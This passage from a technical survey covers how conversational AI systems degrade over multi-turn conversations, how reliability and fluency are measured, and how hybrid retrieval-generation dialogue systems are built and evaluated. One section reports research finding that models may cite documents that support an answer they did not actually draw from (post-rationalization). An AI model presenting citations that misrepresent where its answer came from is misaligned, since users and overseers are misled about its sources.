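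A consistent reply can also be false. Suppose the system has answered "Can I return headphones?" with "Yes, within 30 days", and the customer then asks "What if I've opened them?" The correct answer is 14 days, but the earlier reply is now part of the input and makes the system more likely to repeat "30", which would be consistent but false. The correct answer seems to contradict the first one, although the first was right for unopened headphones.

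### Requests spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early test of this difficulty in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of about 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school math problems. One math problem became "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages for how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many Jay needs and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

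They compared giving a model the instruction in pieces over several turns with giving it the original instruction in one message, and with giving it all the pieces at once as a list. Fifteen models attempted each version ten times, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived over several turns. GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the test, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on databases and from 91.7 to 70.7 on math. With the list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions did little harm.

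Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their scores varied far more from run to run.

Laban and colleagues trace this to several behaviors. The models offered full answers before they had all the information, much like answering "30 days" before finding out whether the headphones are open. They filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those first answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions.

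Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions. When the instructions were split across turns, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions.

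The simulation was artificial and may overstate or understate the problem. Real people seldom reveal exactly one fact per message, but the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and never changed its mind. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) also point out that they scored each conversation by its best attempt, which gave the models several chances. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance fell even when the instruction was split over only two turns, as the questions about the headphones are.

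### Have newer models closed the gap?

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test with newer models and found a drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, compared old and new models on the same six kinds of task. When instructions arrived in pieces, GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19.3 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Between the two OpenAI models, the loss shrank by nearly a third.

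To test whether a model's own earlier replies caused the failures, they also replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and generated the final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this corrected 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. The average gain across all tasks was only 2.7 points. Earlier replies are therefore part of the cause, but deleting all of them is a poor remedy because some contain useful work.

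The improvement is very uneven across tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of Laban's tasks and scored only the final reply, which is stricter than crediting the best attempt. Eight models averaged 91.7% with everything in one message and 55.4% over several turns. Two of the newer ones show how much depends on the task:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
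|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Math | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Databases | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool use | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has almost closed the gap in code, perhaps because developers have put so much effort into coding assistants. The database results warrant some caution because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% over several turns, an oddly narrow range that may partly reflect the test itself.

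Average accuracy also fell, to 47.4%, when the simulated user suggested a change and then rejected it, although the task stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat anything the user has mentioned as still in effect. A customer who says "Actually, never mind the speaker, just the headphones" might still get an answer that covers the speaker. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* also found this weakness in its 2026 tests, with drops of up to roughly 30% when users changed their requests during the conversation.

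Models also score lower on real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, but scored lower on both. The follow-up questions may be harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of conversation as Laban's do.

Researchers disagree about what would close the rest of the gap. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models misread what users want and that making them larger won't be enough. It proposes a second model that rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction. But in *Found in Conversation* (2026), training without that extra step raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Reasoning before answering also seems to help more than it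 once did. The two reasoning models in Laban's 2025 test deteriorated much like the others, whereas *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports gains of 7 to 14 points on its multi-turn benchmark when models reason first.

Giving the model documents doesn't remove the problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split factual questions over several turns and tested ten models with and without retrieval. Answer quality fell by 17% without retrieval and 11.7% with it. The smaller percentage is a little misleading because scores with retrieval started much higher, and in absolute terms they fell slightly more, by 5.1 points against 4.0.

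## How reliability and fluency are measured

Reliability and fluency scores depend on how researchers judge the replies. Having people read every reply takes time and money, so many studies use automatic measures. Some common ones can give a false reply a much higher score than a true one.

### Counting shared words

The simplest measure counts the words that a reply shares with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave at that point in the conversation. Precision, P, is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply. F1 combines them:

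F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) introduced Knowledge F1. It uses the same formula as standard F1, but compares the system's reply with the passage that the human writer consulted when writing their own reply. A high score is meant to show that the system is using relevant knowledge.

Here is how four replies score against the policy sentence, "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days":

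| Reply | Words shared | F1 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "Opened headphones may not be returned within 14 days" | 8 of 9 | 0.94 | No |
| "Opened headphones may be returned within 40 days" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | No |
| "You have two weeks to send them back once opened" | 1 of 10 | 0.11 | Yes |

The formula gives "14" no more weight than "be", so changing "14" to "40" in the eight-word sentence lowers precision, recall and F1 only to 0.875. The paraphrase shares only "opened" with the policy, so its precision is 1/10, its recall is 1/8 and its F1 is about 0.11.

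This can badly distort a comparison between systems. Suppose assistant A always copies the policy, B copies it half the time and otherwise uses the paraphrase, and C copies it but writes "40" in one reply out of ten. Their average scores are 1.00, 0.56 and 0.99. B never misleads anyone, but its natural wording lowers its score by nearly half, which makes the trade-off between reliability and fluency look larger than it is. C misleads a tenth of its customers and still scores almost as high as A, so the trade-off looks smaller than it is if a more fluent system makes errors like C's.

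People don't score highly on Knowledge F1 either. Shuster and colleagues found that human replies scored 35.9 out of 100 in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one of two people chatting could consult Wikipedia, and only 5.2 in a set of conversations about movies. BART, a language model from 2019, scored 61.2 on the Wikipedia conversations when it had the right passage, well above the human replies it had learned from, probably because it borrowed more of the passage's wording. Knowledge F1 is still useful for checking whether a model uses its passage at all, since BART scored only 17.7 without one.

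Shuster and colleagues also proposed Rare F1, which gives a reply no credit for common words like "be" but doesn't help with paraphrases. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) tested a broad set of automatic measures and found that they also relied substantially on word overlap. The measures ranked supported paraphrases poorly and gave low scores to supported replies when the source was long.

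### Asking people

People can recognize a paraphrase, so researchers check automatic measures against human ratings. For reliability, a common scheme is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in which raters apply Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test. The two-week paraphrase should pass this test and the 40-day reply should fail. *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Aksitov, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used AIS on a Google model's replies in 100 factual conversations. Five people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether they understood it and whether the evidence contradicted it, and the majority decided.

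For fluency, Aksitov and colleagues turned to sensibleness and specificity, which Google had introduced in 2020 with its Meena chatbot. Raters decide whether a reply makes sense in the conversation and whether it is specific to it. The combined score is the average:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

Rating replies only on whether they are sensible and specific can give a false reply full marks. "That depends on the product" is sensible but not very specific, while "You have 40 days if they're opened" is both, even though it is false. Averaging the two scores also hides differences between systems, because one that scores 95% on one measure and 45% on the other gets the same 70% as one that scores 70% on both.

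Sensibleness ratings can reflect factual accuracy when an error is obvious. Only two of five raters found a reply sensible when it claimed that Samoa is the last place to welcome the New Year because it is the first to see the sunrise. Few raters would notice a less obvious error, such as "40 days".

Aksitov and colleagues automated this rating with a language model, whose ratings differed from the raters' about 4% of the time. This is less impressive than it seems because about 90% or more of the large model's replies counted as sensible when it had the right evidence, so a judge that always answered "sensible" would also have agreed with the raters most of the time.

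Human ratings also depend on the set-up. Aksitov and colleagues had raters judge two replies to the same conversation one after the other, instead of in separate rounds. On several questions, raters then scored the replies generated without random sampling higher and the others lower. Attribution ratings matched across the two set-ups 93% of the time, which is a realistic ceiling for an automatic measure.

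A rating question can also be too easy. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to score replies from 1 to 4 on faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness. Replies from two leading 2024 models and from humans all scored 3.9 or 4.0 for naturalness, so this rating could hardly distinguish them.

### Checking whether the source supports the reply

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. If the first text is the policy, a good model should accept an answer of "two weeks" and reject one of "40 days", however many words each answer shares with the policy.

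Aksitov and colleagues got their best early results by adding the user's question to both texts, because a reply such as "14 days" means little without it. The model's verdicts matched the AIS ratings 75% of the time. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched 60%. They suspected that the evidence, which could run to 900 tokens, was too long. They therefore divided it into windows of two sentences, scored the reply against each window and kept the highest score:

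score = max over windows w of entail(w, reply)

This raised the agreement to 87%, not far below the 93% for the two human set-ups. The figure may be slightly too high, since the window size was chosen to best match the ratings, which covered only 200 replies. Short windows can also miss support that is spread across a document. If a policy defines "opened" in its first paragraph and gives the return period in its fifth, no two neighboring sentences support the whole reply.

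A measure that works on one dataset may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers against human labels. They used AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a supported answer above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on a set of short factual answers, the best of the eight, but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which compares word vectors instead of exact words, scored 0.69 on the short answers and 0.91 on the long ones.

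The failure was specific to that entailment model. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.72 on the long answers, and MiniCheck, a model built to check text against documents, reached 0.85. Answer length can't fully explain the failure, because the same model was the best scorer on a different set of long answers with shorter evidence. Picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets also worked poorly. On the fourth, it scored an average of 0.17 lower than the best available scorer. Ding and colleagues recommend testing each candidate on a human-labeled sample of the data it will be used on, which for a shop would be its own customers' questions.

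A single verdict is also not very informative when a reply is partly right. Claim-by-claim methods such as FActScore (2023) split a reply into small factual claims and report the share that a source supports. "You can return opened headphones within 14 days for a full refund" makes three claims: that returns are possible, that the limit is 14 days and that the refund is full. The policy sentence supports two of them, so the score is 0.67. Because all claims count equally, the 40-day reply scores 0.5 for correctly stating that returns are possible, and a system could raise its score by adding trivial true statements. "Yes, you can return them" scores 1.0 although it omits the deadline.

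The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation program run by the US standards institute NIST, grades each sentence of an answer by how well the cited passage supports it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the grades as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision is the sum of the grades divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences. For example, if an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Assessors check only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence that needs two passages can get a lower grade than it deserves.

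### Language models as judges

A language model can do this grading if given the reply, the passage and instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 systems. When the assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o gave the same grade in 56% of 6,742 cases. Given how often each used the three grades, chance would have produced about 34% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is therefore only about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, choosing "no support" in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors.

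Agreement rose to 72% on another set of topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own. Some of that increase probably came from assessors deferring to the model.

But the human grades were not clearly better than GPT-4o's. Another person reread a sample of the disagreements and, in the from-scratch cases, agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Assessors had sometimes missed support in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o had sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. GPT-4o was more dependable for comparing whole systems. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.79 with those based on human grades, where 1 would mean an identical order.

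Newer judges can match people more closely. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 agreed with two annotators on 82% to 95% of claims. The annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims that both labeled, so the models did about as well as another person would. However, the samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected, so the percentages may differ in ordinary use.

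Ding and colleagues found a larger gap. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Two models can make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Used as a scorer, Opus 4.8 had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92, never falling to chance level. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of its outputs contained no usable score.

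Matching averages can also hide disagreement between a model judge and human raters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 gave its replies an average of 1.67 out of 2 for groundedness, or support from the retrieved text, and human raters gave 1.63. Yet kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on individual replies, was only 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. Overly generous and overly harsh verdicts can cancel out in an average, but both would matter to a shop that used the judge to block bad replies.

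Some scoring errors are hard to predict. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a German reply that correctly named a fictional dragon and quoted the sentence that proved the answer. The judge gave the reply the minimum score of 1, apparently because it included an extra framing sentence, while a human reviewer gave it a 4.

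A good measure of faithfulness may not predict which reply people prefer. Katsis and colleagues found that a faithfulness judge tracked human ratings of faithfulness well, but its correlation with overall preference was 0.01. Another measure, which has a language model guess the question from the reply and compares the guess with the real question, had a correlation of −0.03 with preference. It suits conversation poorly because a follow-up such as "What if I've opened them?" cannot be guessed from the reply alone.

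### Correct citations that don't explain the answer

A cited page may support an answer even though the model may not have used that page to produce it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. Faithfulness in the usual sense requires only support.

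In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a supporting document. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then looked for a document to support it, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. Systems that write an answer first and search for citations afterwards post-rationalize by design.

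One experiment tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. The researchers took short phrases that the model had supported with citations, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without any context to other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

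These results suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words. They don't show that 57% of its ordinary citations are post-rationalized, because the added phrases made the documents look more like real support. The study also tested only one model, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that changing the documents may have affected how the model produced its answers.

The difference would matter when the shop changed its policy. A model that wrote "14 days" because many shops allow 14 days could cite the policy page correctly for months. If the shop then cut the period to 7 days and updated the page, the model might still write "14 days" and cite the same page. Staff could test for this in advance by changing the number in a private copy of the page and checking whether the model's answer changes.

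## Hybrids that choose between or rewrite stored replies

A dialogue system with both a stored set of vetted replies and a generative model can combine them in several ways. In routing, the system sends a stored reply when it finds a confident match and generates one otherwise. In reranking, it scores stored and generated replies together and sends the one that scores highest. In rewriting, the model edits a stored reply to fit the conversation. Researchers tried all three between 2016 and 2021, mostly on casual chat. Routing is still in use, for example in the maternal-health assistant of Jha and colleagues.

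### Routing

*AliMe Chat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a router that Alibaba added to its shopping assistant. The assistant received millions of questions a day, and the router was meant for the roughly 5% that were chat. The team collected question–answer pairs from five months of conversations between customers and staff, then removed anything containing business keywords, which left about 9.2 million pairs. Questions about return policies, for example, would therefore have been outside the router's scope.

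The router works in three steps:

1. A word-based search fetches the ten stored questions most similar to the customer's, along with their answers.
2. A sequence-to-sequence model calculates how probable it finds each word of each stored answer, and the average over the words is the answer's score.
3. If the best score is at least 0.19, the system sends that answer. Otherwise, it generates one.

The score measures how expected an answer is, not whether it is true. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 100 shops, the model gives "30" a probability of 0.60 and "14" a probability of 0.25. Changing "14" to "30" in the eight-word policy sentence would raise its score by (0.60 − 0.25)/8, or about 0.04.

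On 600 test questions, the system sent a stored answer 535 times and generated one 65 times. A business analyst accepted 60.0% of its answers, compared with 47.1% for search alone and 52.0% for generation alone. Search with the new scoring but no generation reached 56.2%, so about 9 points of the gain over search alone came from choosing better among stored answers and about 4 from generation. A higher threshold would have done slightly better, but the team kept the threshold at 0.19 because generated answers were harder to control and explain.

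To be fully suitable, an answer had to be grammatical, related to the question, well phrased, independent of context and not too general. None of these five rules required it to be true. The 60.0% figure also includes answers that met only the first three rules. In a live test, the analyst accepted 60.4% of the router's answers and 40.9% of the old search system's. Only 12% of the router's answers met all five rules.

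Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations*, describe a newer router for customer support at Oracle, a software company. It combines the customer's message with the conversation history and measures how similar the result is to each question it has a stored reply for. By default, the highest similarity, c, determines what happens:

- If c is above 0.85, the system sends the stored reply.
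- If c is between 0.5 and 0.85, it fetches the stored reply, generates another with RAG, and has a language model blend them.
- If c is 0.5 or lower, it sends the RAG reply.

Blending can go wrong when the two replies disagree. The instructions tell the model to favor the reply with the higher weight, which is c for the stored reply and 1 − c for the RAG reply. If "What if I've opened them?" matches the 30-day reply with c = 0.70, the instructions favor "30 days" over a RAG reply with the correct 14 days. The weight reflects how similar the questions are, and the user's question is very similar to the stored one.

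Users' ratings also move the upper threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + λ × (share of negative ratings − share of positive ratings)

Here λ controls the size of the step. Complaints about a stored reply raise the threshold, so the system sends it less often. This works if users can recognize a bad answer. A customer with opened headphones who is wrongly told "30 days" will probably be pleased, and a positive rating would make the system more likely to repeat the mistake.

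Pattnayak and colleagues report 95% accuracy and an average response time of 180 milliseconds. They tested the system on 10,000 of the company's own support questions, which they divided into three types:

| Type of question | Share of test | Stored replies only | RAG only | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a stored reply | 40% | 93%, 65 ms | 91%, 376 ms | 96%, 65 ms |
| Needs both sources | 30% | 49%, 65 ms | 92%, 381 ms | 96%, 182 ms |
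| Has no stored reply | 30% | 5%, 75 ms | 90%, 379 ms | 93%, 379 ms |
| All | 100% | 53%, 68 ms | 91%, 380 ms | 95%, 180 ms |

The router's average response time depends heavily on this mix of questions. If only 10% had a stored reply and 60% had none, it would be about 290 ms. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the router's times average 194 ms when weighted by question type, not 180 ms. On questions that need both sources, the router takes less than half as long as RAG alone, which is odd because it runs RAG and then a further step. Caching might explain this.

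For a question with a stored reply, the system's answer counted as "accurate" if it fetched the right one. For other questions, the reply's vector had to be at least 90% similar to that of a reference answer. Changing "14" to "30" in a sentence can leave its vector nearly the same, so a reply with the wrong deadline could count as accurate.

### How misrouting changes the error rate

Suppose that 70 of every 100 questions have a suitable stored reply and 30 do not. Stored replies are wrong 2% of the time because some are out of date, and generated replies are wrong 20% of the time. If the router never makes a mistake, the overall error rate is

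0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.014 + 0.060 = 0.074

or 7.4%. The generator causes 6 of those 7.4 errors, so improving it would help more than correcting the last few outdated replies.

Real routers do make mistakes. This table shows the effect of sending a few questions the wrong way, assuming that a stored reply to a question it doesn't cover is always wrong:

| Routing | Errors from stored replies | Errors from generation | Total per 100 |
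|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 5 covered questions go to the generator | 1.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| 5 uncovered questions get a stored reply | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| Both | 6.3 | 6.0 | 12.3 |

Giving a stored reply to an uncovered question adds 0.80 errors on average, because the stored reply is always wrong, while the generator would have been wrong only a fifth of the time. Sending a covered question to the generator adds 0.18. Raising the threshold therefore reduces errors as long as it sends no more than about four covered questions to the generator for every uncovered question it keeps from getting a stored reply.

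Routing probably reduces errors by less than the gap between 7.4% and 20% suggests, because staff tend to write replies for common, simple questions, which are also easier for a model. If the generator got only 8% of the 70 covered questions wrong, generating every reply would give an error rate of 0.70 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 11.6%. Routing would then prevent 4.2 errors per 100 questions, and giving stored replies to six uncovered questions would more than cancel that benefit.

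### Reranking

A router like Alibaba's decides whether to generate a reply before it has a generated one to evaluate. The system in *Two are Better than One* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2016) generates a reply first, then chooses between it and a stored one. The stored replies come from about 7 million message–reply pairs collected from Chinese forums, microblogs and question-and-answer sites. When a message arrives, the system fetches up to 1,000 pairs whose messages share words with it, and a classifier picks the best stored reply. A generator uses both the message and that reply to write a new one. The classifier then scores both replies against the message, and the system sends the one with the higher score.

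Three people rated the replies to 79 randomly chosen messages as 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good):

| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Plain generation | 0.907 |
| Generation given a stored reply | 0.966 |
| Stored reply only | 0.996 |
| Reranking of stored and plain generated replies | 1.030 |
| Full system | 1.131 |

The full system scored highest, but its average was only slightly above borderline. It beat stored replies by 0.135 points, equivalent to each rater moving about 11 of the 79 replies up one grade. The gain from showing the generator a stored reply was equivalent to moving about five replies up one grade. The raters also often disagreed (kappa was 0.28), so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

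The reranker used both kinds of reply, choosing the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 45% when the generator had not seen a stored reply. But the reply it chose could still be unhelpful. When somebody asked for health products for a pregnant woman, the stored reply was a question about maternity clothes, and the system instead sent the generated reply, a question about skin care.

Yang and colleagues replaced Song's hand-designed scoring features with a neural network in 2019. They used a million Twitter exchanges about places such as restaurants, along with visitors' tips from the website Foursquare. For each message, nine stored replies competed with one generated reply. Labeling good and bad candidates by hand would have been expensive, so they treated those that shared the most words with the real reply as good. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the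 loss for each pair of candidates was

max(0, 1 − score of good candidate + score of bad candidate)

It reaches zero only when the good candidate scores at least one point higher. As with other measures based on shared words, a reply with one wrong number could count as a good example.

Three people rated the replies to 400 messages from 0 to 2. The "tips" version used a generator that could read the Foursquare tips:

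| System | Appropriateness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Generation with tips | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Top stored reply from search | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid with plain generation | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Hybrid with tips | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The hybrids beat every other system, but generation may have contributed little. The ranker selected the plain generated reply only 8.7% of the time and the one written with tips 13.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from choosing among the ten candidates at random. The plain hybrid kept the search engine's first choice for only 13.5% of messages, so most of the improvement probably came from reordering the stored replies. Yang and colleagues did not test the ranker on stored replies alone, which would have shown how much generation added. The ranker's input also did not include the tips, so it could not favor a reply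 for agreeing with them.

A reranking system can also restrict when generated replies may compete with stored ones. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for health counseling, such as helping people stop smoking. Experts write replies for each stage of the conversation, and a filter removes offensive or dangerous generated text before the ranking. At the end of a stage, rules give priority to the experts' replies so that the conversation moves on as planned. The paper reports no test results for the proposal. The filter also might not catch a wrong number.

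### Rewriting, and how it fails

Rewriting is meant to turn a stored sentence such as "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" into a reply that fits the conversation, such as "Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30". Routing and reranking can produce that reply only if the generator writes it independently. In *Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018), a retrieval system selects a stored reply and adds it to the conversation text, and a generator writes its reply from the combined text.

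At first, the generator mostly ignored the stored reply, as its perplexity suggested. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the replies people gave. It was 31.4 with no stored reply, 31.8 with a retrieved one and 32.0 with a random one, so retrieval didn't improve the generator's predictions.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation*, trace the problem to the fact that a message can have many good replies. Suppose the training data contain the question "Can I return headphones?" and the answer "Yes, within 30 days", but the system retrieves "Do you have the receipt?" The retrieved reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help the model predict the answer in the data. After many such examples, the model learns to ignore retrieved replies.

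The obvious remedy is to train with stored replies closer to the real ones. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which describes Facebook's BlenderBot, sometimes used the real reply as the stored reply in training. But this teaches the model to copy the stored reply even when it doesn't fit. In one test by Han and colleagues, somebody mentioned being constantly busy at work, and the system retrieved "It's hard to get anything done with coworkers around." The model rearranged those words into a reply that included "anything done with coworkers gets to get done with anything".

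Han and colleagues looked for a middle course. They searched for stored replies similar in meaning to the real one, then removed those with nearly the same wording. They also gave less weight to any that didn't suit the conversation. The table shows how much each model copied, measured by word pairs shared with the stored reply (BLEU-2), and its perplexity when given a stored reply close in meaning to the real one:

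| Stored reply used in training | Shared word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for the conversation | 0.030 | 13.37 |
| Sometimes the real reply | 0.319 | 16.99 |
| Similar meaning, different wording | 0.102 | 11.53 |

The third model copied a moderate amount and predicted real replies best, but its advantage was smaller in human ratings. Excluding ties, raters found its replies more appropriate than the second model's 53.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They preferred its replies to those from plain generation 57.7% of the time, which was statistically significant.

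Weston and colleagues had handled the two failures more crudely. They cut the speaker's profile from the start of the conversation text to make their generator use the stored reply. The generator then copied more, but it often spoiled a sentence by changing a word or two, such as by replacing "peak" with "glacier" in a story about a jazz concert. So they added a rule that the system sends the stored reply unchanged if more than 60% of the words match.

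With both changes, about half of the replies were copies or near copies. People who chatted with the system rated its engagingness 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for stored replies alone and 2.70 for plain generation. Stored replies still scored slightly higher for fluency (3.83 against 3.74).

The 60% rule would be risky for the shop because counting matching words can't distinguish a necessary edit from a copying mistake. Suppose the system retrieves "Unopened headphones may be returned within 30 days" and the generator correctly changes it to "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days". Six of the eight words match, or 75%, so the system would discard the correction and send the retrieved sentence.

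Wu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Response Generation by Context-aware Prototype Editing*, gave the generator more guidance about what to change. Their system finds an earlier message similar to the new one and retrieves its reply. It then lists the words that occur in only one of the two messages and combines their vectors into an "edit vector" that guides the rewriting. In their example, the earlier message is about eating tofu and vegetables and the new one is about dessert. The stored reply, "Raw green vegetables are very beneficial for your health", should become "Desserts are very bad for your health".

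The model can edit "beneficial" to "bad" because it has learned that people often call desserts unhealthy. General knowledge of this kind can't answer the headphones question. If the earlier question was "Can I return unopened headphones?" and the new one is "Can I return opened headphones?", the edit vector records only that "opened" replaces "unopened". Because the number 14 doesn't appear in its input, the model can easily produce "Opened headphones may be returned within 30 days", which is fluent but false.

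Wu and colleagues trained on pairs of replies with a Jaccard similarity between 0.3 and 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two replies share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The 14-day and 30-day sentences share six of ten words, a similarity of 0.6, so they would qualify as a training pair. The model would learn that such an edit is possible, but not which number applies to a product it hasn't seen. On chat from the Chinese site Douban, the edited replies were more relevant than stored replies or those of ordinary generative models. But the system considered only one message at a time, so it couldn't have handled "What if I've opened them?"

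Copying is less of a problem if the generator isn't given the stored words. *Controlling Dialogue Generation with Semantic Exemplars* (2020) converts the stored reply into semantic frames, which are labels for the kinds of event or idea it contains. Raters preferred its replies to those of models given the words. This method suits chat, where the general idea is enough. For a return policy, a frame might record that there is a time limit but not the number of days.

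### Whether the studies checked facts

Most of these studies rated how well a reply suited the conversation. Yang and colleagues asked their raters whether a reply gave "useful and factual" information, but they describe no fact-checking. Often there was no fact to check. In one conversation from Weston and colleagues, the speaker is a made-up character who comes from Mississippi in the stored reply and Tennessee in the rewritten one, so neither reply is false.

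When the facts matter, suitability ratings can miss false statements, just as sensibleness ratings can. A reranker that always chose "Sure, you have 30 days!" over the stiff but correct 14-day sentence might earn better ratings while misleading every customer who had opened their headphones. The higher ratings are good evidence that hybrids produced more suitable replies, but they can't show that hybrids made fewer false statements.

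*Retrieval-based Goal-Oriented Dialogue Generation* (2019) came closer to measuring accuracy. Its hybrid used a stored example to help generate each reply, and the evaluation included whether the system supplied the information users requested. Adding retrieval brought very large gains over comparable models without it. The researchers interpreted the results as showing that models without retrieval tended to give details from the wrong domain, as if a customer asking about a hotel were told about a train. The measure does not check every statement in a reply.

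The Oracle team also had three support experts read 500 of its router's dialogues, and they found errors in 32, or 6.4%. Eleven involved long conversations, where the system became slow or lost track of the subject. Eight came from incomplete or outdated documents, seven from misrouting, and six from misread user feedback, such as a poor rating for a correct but slow reply. Pattnayak and colleagues say that stored replies reduce the chance of hallucination on common questions, which is plausible. But they don't report a similar review of dialogues from RAG alone, so there is no baseline for the 6.4%.

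## Hybrids that write from retrieved documents, and where errors enter

A system that edits a stored reply can't reliably write "14 days" if the number 14 is missing from its input. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the number by searching the shop's documents and writing the reply from the passages it finds. Staff then maintain one policy page instead of a separate reply for every combination of product, condition and gift.

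In exchange, the reply depends on more steps. The system decides whether to search, rewrites the customer's question, retrieves and ranks passages, writes a reply, and declines if the passages don't contain the answer. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time and no step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole process works only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

### How the first designs combined passages

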